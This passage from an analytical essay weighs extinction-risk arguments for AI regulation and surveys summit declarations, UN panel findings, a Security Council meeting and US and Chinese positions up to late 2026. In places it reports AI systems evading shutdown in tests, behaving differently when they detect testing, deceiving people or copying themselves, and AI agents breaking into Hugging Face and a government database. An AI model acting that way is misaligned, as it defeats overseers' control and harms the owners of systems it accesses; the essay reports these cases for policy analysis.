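Some advocates of strict measures would say that the slow progress in Geneva proves their point. Governments can recover from a cyberattack or an accident and then improve their rules, as they have with most technologies, but they could not do so after extinction. Anyone who rejects the extinction claim therefore gives up a strong reason to act before there is clear evidence of harm.

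This argument has some force, but two of the other dangers are also hard to reverse. If a model can help people make pathogens, nobody can recall it once its weights are public, and a group that used AI to seize power might be impossible to remove. Both dangers are reasons to act early, whereas governments can correct unequal access and incompatible rules later with little extra difficulty.

Talk of extinction also seems to be a poor way to get the public to demand action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have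 never experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously and want policies to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to look for this result.

They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In various polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, surveyed people in five countries in June 2025, they ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

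The results are limited as evidence about global governance for two reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues collected them before the break-ins by AI agents and the warnings from company researchers in 2026, which may have made the danger feel less remote. Also, voters who worry about jobs and children will probably ask for national laws, such as age limits for chatbots or help for unemployed workers, which a government can pass without consulting other countries. Messages about everyday harms may therefore be the best way to build support for regulating AI but do little for a treaty, which depends more on officials and diplomats.

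Extinction is much harder to replace as a reason for prohibiting superintelligence. Most of the other dangers have less drastic remedies. Someone who wanted a ban because of unemployment, for example, would have to explain why taxes, benefits and retraining were not enough. The exceptions are a permanent dictatorship and a permanent loss of control in which people survive. Either would be terrible enough to justify great sacrifices to prevent it, but the evidence for these risks has the same weaknesses as the evidence for extinction risk, so basing the case for a ban on them instead would not make it much easier to prove.

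### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction harms the case for regulation because it draws attention away from what AI is already doing. *Nature* made this criticism in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In Britain, the House of Lords said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. It added that catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out.

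*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the Lords' view but argues that neither fears of an apocalypse nor the usual lists of immediate harms describe the dangers to poorer countries well. Its example is Kenya, which suffered from organised misinformation even before language models made it cheaper to produce. On this view, wealthy countries decide which risks count as global, and could overlook serious harms elsewhere even if they stopped talking about extinction.

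Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes another version of the charge in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that promises about AGI serve the companies and investors who make them. People can soon check ordinary hype about a new product by buying the product and seeing whether it works. "Deep hype" is a promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. Uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will come and what it will do sustains these promises, which attract money.

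Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that claims of existential risk let investors present a reckless gamble as a moral duty, and let a few companies present themselves as the proper guardians of the technology. In this view, such claims also make democratic oversight look slow and regulation look obsolete. Milton Mueller similarly complains that the idea of AGI distorts digital governance, but Belsunces Gonçalves puts more emphasis on money.

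Some examples fit this account. Abiri notes that in 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" from AI but argued that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. A warning of that kind can encourage a government to support its own companies. But Amodei called for slower development in 2026, and many people who fear extinction want to prohibit the product that investors are paying for, so the same fear can support opposite policies. *Deep Hype* is also a theoretical paper that interprets statements by industry leaders. It explains how such talk could weaken regulation, but doesn't measure whether it has. Its description of AGI as a promise that nobody can check is less convincing after several years in which AI repeatedly did better than forecasters expected.

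Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports their three online experiments, run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people.

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
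| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

In each experiment, some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter.

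People who read about existential risks became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, that belief should have fallen. In the third experiment, all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

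One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference was not quite statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. The third, larger experiment found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as showing no consistent evidence of distraction.

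The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so fear of one danger drives out fear of another. But they measured only the immediate effect of a few headlines, and months of alarming news might have a different effect. The participants were also members of the public, whereas critics are often more concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

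Survey participants can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software without worrying less about either, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year has to choose their subjects. If it spends three on superintelligence, it may drop three on discrimination, or three on something unrelated to AI. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same choice, although fear of extinction might also attract donors who would not otherwise have funded work on AI. To find out whether the extinction debate takes resources from other AI problems or adds to them, researchers would have to follow hearings, grants and regulators' staffing over several years and compare places where the debate was prominent with places where it was not.

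## The reasons governments have given

Governments have signed several international statements on AI since 2023, none of which lists human extinction as a danger. The wording has changed with the host, the signatories and, in 2026, current events.

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. A week before the summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk at the time. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already quoted the statement to the European Parliament.

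The Bletchley Declaration, signed at the summit by 28 countries and the EU, warned of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not mention the extinction risk that concerned both leaders. The signatories, including the United States and China, were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration required little of them beyond building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing their own national policies.

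Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. They recognised "severe" risks from models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The second risk is a form of loss of control, though the ministers did not use that phrase. They also wanted to identify thresholds above which a model would be too risky without safeguards, a step towards common testing standards. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

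In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mainly with access, jobs, energy use and public trust. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The two governments rejected the same text for nearly opposite reasons, so a refusal to sign is poor evidence of what a government thinks about extinction risk.

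More than 80 countries and organisations, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through access to computing power, skills and useful applications, and it leaves safety largely to voluntary measures.

None of the four summit texts mentions extinction or existential risk, and only the first describes the possible harm as catastrophic. The language became milder as the number of signatories grew. One likely reason is that most of the later signatories do not build advanced AI and have more immediate worries about it. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The governments of such countries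 may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about a danger that only two countries could create.

### The UN's scientific panel

Both figures come from the first report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which also wrote the September brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025. Its 40 members come from every UN region and serve in a personal capacity. Two come from the United States and two from China. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Only two governments, including the American one, voted against appointing the members in February 2026.

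The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to record what scientists know and where they agree and disagree. It describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (2026), so it can report that safeguards are weak but cannot recommend a licensing system or a ban. The panel closely resembles the body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that researchers proposed in 2023, so governments already have part of the first level of measures.

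In its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel adds in the executive summary that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". For example, the panel says, people without expertise could use AI for cyberattacks, fraud or the misuse of biotechnology. People could also fail to control highly autonomous systems, because there are no reliable methods for controlling them and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have already broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

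The executive summary does not mention extinction or existential risk, and it does not define "catastrophic" or give probabilities. Its examples of misuse run from financial manipulation to biotechnology, so "catastrophic" could mean anything from a banking crisis to a pandemic that kills millions. The panel's procedure may explain some of this vagueness, because the report represents a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point. Forty people who disagree about the probability of extinction could all accept that the outcomes might be catastrophic, much as people with very different estimates could sign the 2023 statement.

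The panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because they need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. AI changes faster than researchers can study it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI, the best AI score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Government experts also rely mostly on the test results that developers choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

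This supports Bengio's argument that governments may act too late if they wait for proof, but it does not settle how they should respond. They could restrict AI now or pay for better evidence. The panel mostly suggests ways to get better evidence: harder tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring of systems after release. These would be useful whether the risk of extinction was 0.1% or 20%. The panel's next annual report is due before a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

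### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer, some governments returned to the subject of control. On 21 September 2026 the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement by national leaders and ministers. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They added that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They called these risks "serious" but did not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". They also did not use the phrase "loss of control", though they insisted that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

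They asked that companies develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. They asked that governments coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability.

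The last request comes close to the third level of measures, licensing with international verification, but the leaders did not ask for licences and promised only to explore the idea of an institution. News reports overstated the call. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as urging binding safety measures, but nothing in the call would bind any government.

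The call had 22 signatories on 21 September and was still open to others. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. About half of the countries were European, including Germany, Spain and Norway. The others included Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all of the leading models, had not signed by then, and neither had Britain, France, India or Japan.

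A smaller group went further on 9 November, when the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society organisations. All six countries except France had also signed the September call. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists two groups of dangers, misuse (particularly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

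The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing the non-sensitive results. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This is the second level of measures, which leaves enforcement to each country. The signatories said they should act together because no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. This is close to the third premise of the argument from extinction, but they applied it to AI risks in general.

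| Text | Who signed | Gravest danger named | Most demanding measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Catastrophic" harm | Shared research and national policies |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | "Severe" risks, including AI that evades oversight | Common risk thresholds |
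| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US | Unequal access and loss of public trust | Voluntary cooperation |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Weak security and trust, in general terms | Voluntary cooperation |
| September call, 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission (on 21 September) | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Exploring an institution that could enable verification |
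| Paris, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | Weapons misuse and "loss of control" | Common evaluation and compliance with national standards |

Governments that use more alarming language are not necessarily prepared to do more. Governments called the danger catastrophic at Bletchley but agreed on little except research, while the leaders who signed the September call used milder words and were willing to consider international verification.

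### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026, France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month, brought heads of AI companies to the council to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The council had debated AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about those risks, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

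Sam Altman of OpenAI told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast and accurate system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn one another. He also thought companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. His requests to governments were more modest than his 2023 proposal for a body similar to the IAEA.

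Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to citing extinction risk, telling the council that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for countries to verify one another's commitments.

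Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He asked for stronger standards for disclosing incidents and suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents do. But he criticised fear-based narratives, including science-fiction imagery and language that treats AI as if it were human. He thought the biggest danger was unequal access, in which attackers have stronger AI than defenders, or a handful of companies or countries have powerful systems that others lack. For that reason he wanted more open-source AI, which many people who worry about misuse would oppose.

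Altman, Amodei and Delangue all wanted better incident reporting, even though Delangue rejected the kind of warning the other two were giving. They supported the same measure for different reasons, which is the sort of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind. They would probably not agree on a proposal to license open models.

Bengio asked for the most. He said that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release, and that governments should license advanced AI and require liability insurance, as they do in other dangerous industries. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* contains the words "catastrophic" and "loss of control" but neither "extinction" nor "existential". He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he is very unlikely to have left those words out because he rejects the idea. He may have thought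 that ambassadors would respond better to the three threats he named, which were misuse, concentrated power and loss of control.

Most of the council members whose answers reporters described wanted more international rules. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to early atomic energy and called for regulation to "make the most of its potential and avoid the worst". His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said the companies themselves were warning governments not to rely on them to prevent disaster. He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Russia's representative agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each country should choose its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

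France also had to explain why the Security Council, which deals with threats to international peace, should discuss AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France pointed to AI's ability to spread knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. These dangers fit the council's existing work on weapons and terrorism. A government may therefore emphasise misuse because of where it is speaking, whatever it thinks about extinction risk.

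### The American refusal

The United States opposed the plan for global rules. The day before the council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He claimed that the people warning that AI "is going to kill us all" were the same people who had warned about climate change. He refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Roytburg reports that earlier in September Trump had called the existential threat a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

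Trump also gave a competitive reason. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he said in the same speech, and he intended to keep that lead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He added that the United States would be very careful.

These are four separate grounds: the danger is not real, international control would take power from the United States, rules would slow growth, and rules might lose the United States its lead. Only the first is about extinction. If Trump came to believe in the danger, he could still refuse international oversight on the other three grounds, although the argument about growth would be weaker. On Jones's more cautious assumptions, greater wealth alone justifies accepting only a few per cent risk of extinction.

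Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures, though he did not call the danger a hoax. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, he argued that governments should instead build up their own expertise and institutions and share what works.

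Trump thus rejects the argument's first premise, while Kratsios mainly rejects the later claims that national action is inadequate and that international measures would do more good than harm. Evidence of danger might change Trump's mind, but Kratsios would also need evidence that a global institution could reduce the danger without giving foreign governments control over American technology.

The American position still allows some safety measures. The White House accord with AI companies came a week after Trump's speech, but no foreign government took part.

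### China and the talks in Washington

China is much more positive about global governance in principle. At the Security Council's meeting on AI a year earlier, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that the world urgently needed a consensus on global governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). In May 2026 the Chinese ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, linked global governance to development, telling a group of countries working on AI capacity-building that it had to keep up with the technology (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

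At the September meeting, Fu called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation. He also warned countries against forming technological cliques and forcing others to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models, which Chinese companies often release.

China therefore talks about human control of AI, like the countries that signed the September call, but it did not sign. Its interests may partly explain why. International rules that restricted open models would affect Chinese companies, and a limit on the most advanced training could preserve the American lead. Fu did not give these reasons, which are inferred from China's situation. China does not seem to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI. A safety framework that a Chinese government committee published in September 2024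 included the possibility that AI would acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans.

Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump in Washington on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. At the end of their three-day summit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also agreed to improve crisis communication between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details.

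According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This is a new name for AI in general, not an agreement about systems far more capable than people, so it does not support the argument about superintelligence.

The incident channel belongs to the first and least demanding level of measures. Trump accepted it four days after dismissing the fear that AI would kill everyone. Even a government that rejects both extinction risk and global governance can have good reason to want a quick explanation when another country's AI agents break into its computers. The agreement doesn't show that either government would accept limits on its own models.

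### Why the texts leave out extinction

Governments may have left extinction out of these texts because they reject the claim, because they disagree with each other about it, or because other dangers are enough to justify what they want to do. The texts do not show why, since they record what governments agreed to publish rather than what they discussed.

Trump is the only leader for whom there is direct evidence of rejection. The other American signatures and refusals are hard to interpret, because the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Trump administration endorsed the one in New Delhi. The actions of Sunak and von der Leyen are evidence against rejection as a general explanation. Sunak quoted the extinction statement and then hosted a summit whose declaration omitted it. Von der Leyen quoted it in 2023 and signed the September call in 2026. Both evidently thought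 the warning worth repeating but were prepared to support a text without it. But they are only two leaders, and quoting the statement doesn't show how probable they thought extinction was. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, included runaway AI among three "existential threats" in September 2026, but he does not speak for any state.

Disagreement between governments is a plausible reason but harder to demonstrate. When dozens of governments have to approve a statement, they tend to remove whatever some of them dislike, and the mild New Delhi text had the most endorsements. But the United States and China did not sign the September call, so needing their approval cannot by itself explain why it leaves out extinction. The signatories may have hoped that both would join later, or have disagreed among themselves. They promised to address the risks without widening the gap between countries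 in access to AI, which suggests that they had to accommodate governments with different priorities. Drafts or negotiators' notes would be better evidence than the finished text.

The texts best support the explanation that nearer dangers were enough to justify cooperation. In the September call, the leaders cited incidents that had already happened. Two days later, one signatory, the Australian prime minister, revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The November declaration names cyberattacks and weapons. As argued in the previous section, governments can justify shared incident reports or common tests without believing in extinction risk, so they had little reason to start an argument about it.

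This explanation is incomplete because loss of control is also one of the main ways AI might cause extinction. When governments name it, they acknowledge a possible cause without saying how bad the result could be. The phrase can describe both a permanent takeover and the July break-in, which ended within days and killed nobody. Leaders who fear extinction can therefore sign the same sentence as those who expect more break-ins.

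Most likely, nearer dangers were enough to justify the measures governments wanted, and disagreement made stronger language unattractive. This is an inference and may not hold for every signatory. None of these texts proposes a ban on superintelligence, the measure whose justification depends most on the danger of extinction or permanent loss of control. Governments that wanted a ban would have to tell their citizens what danger could justify giving up the technology, and "serious risks to safety and security" would probably not persuade them.
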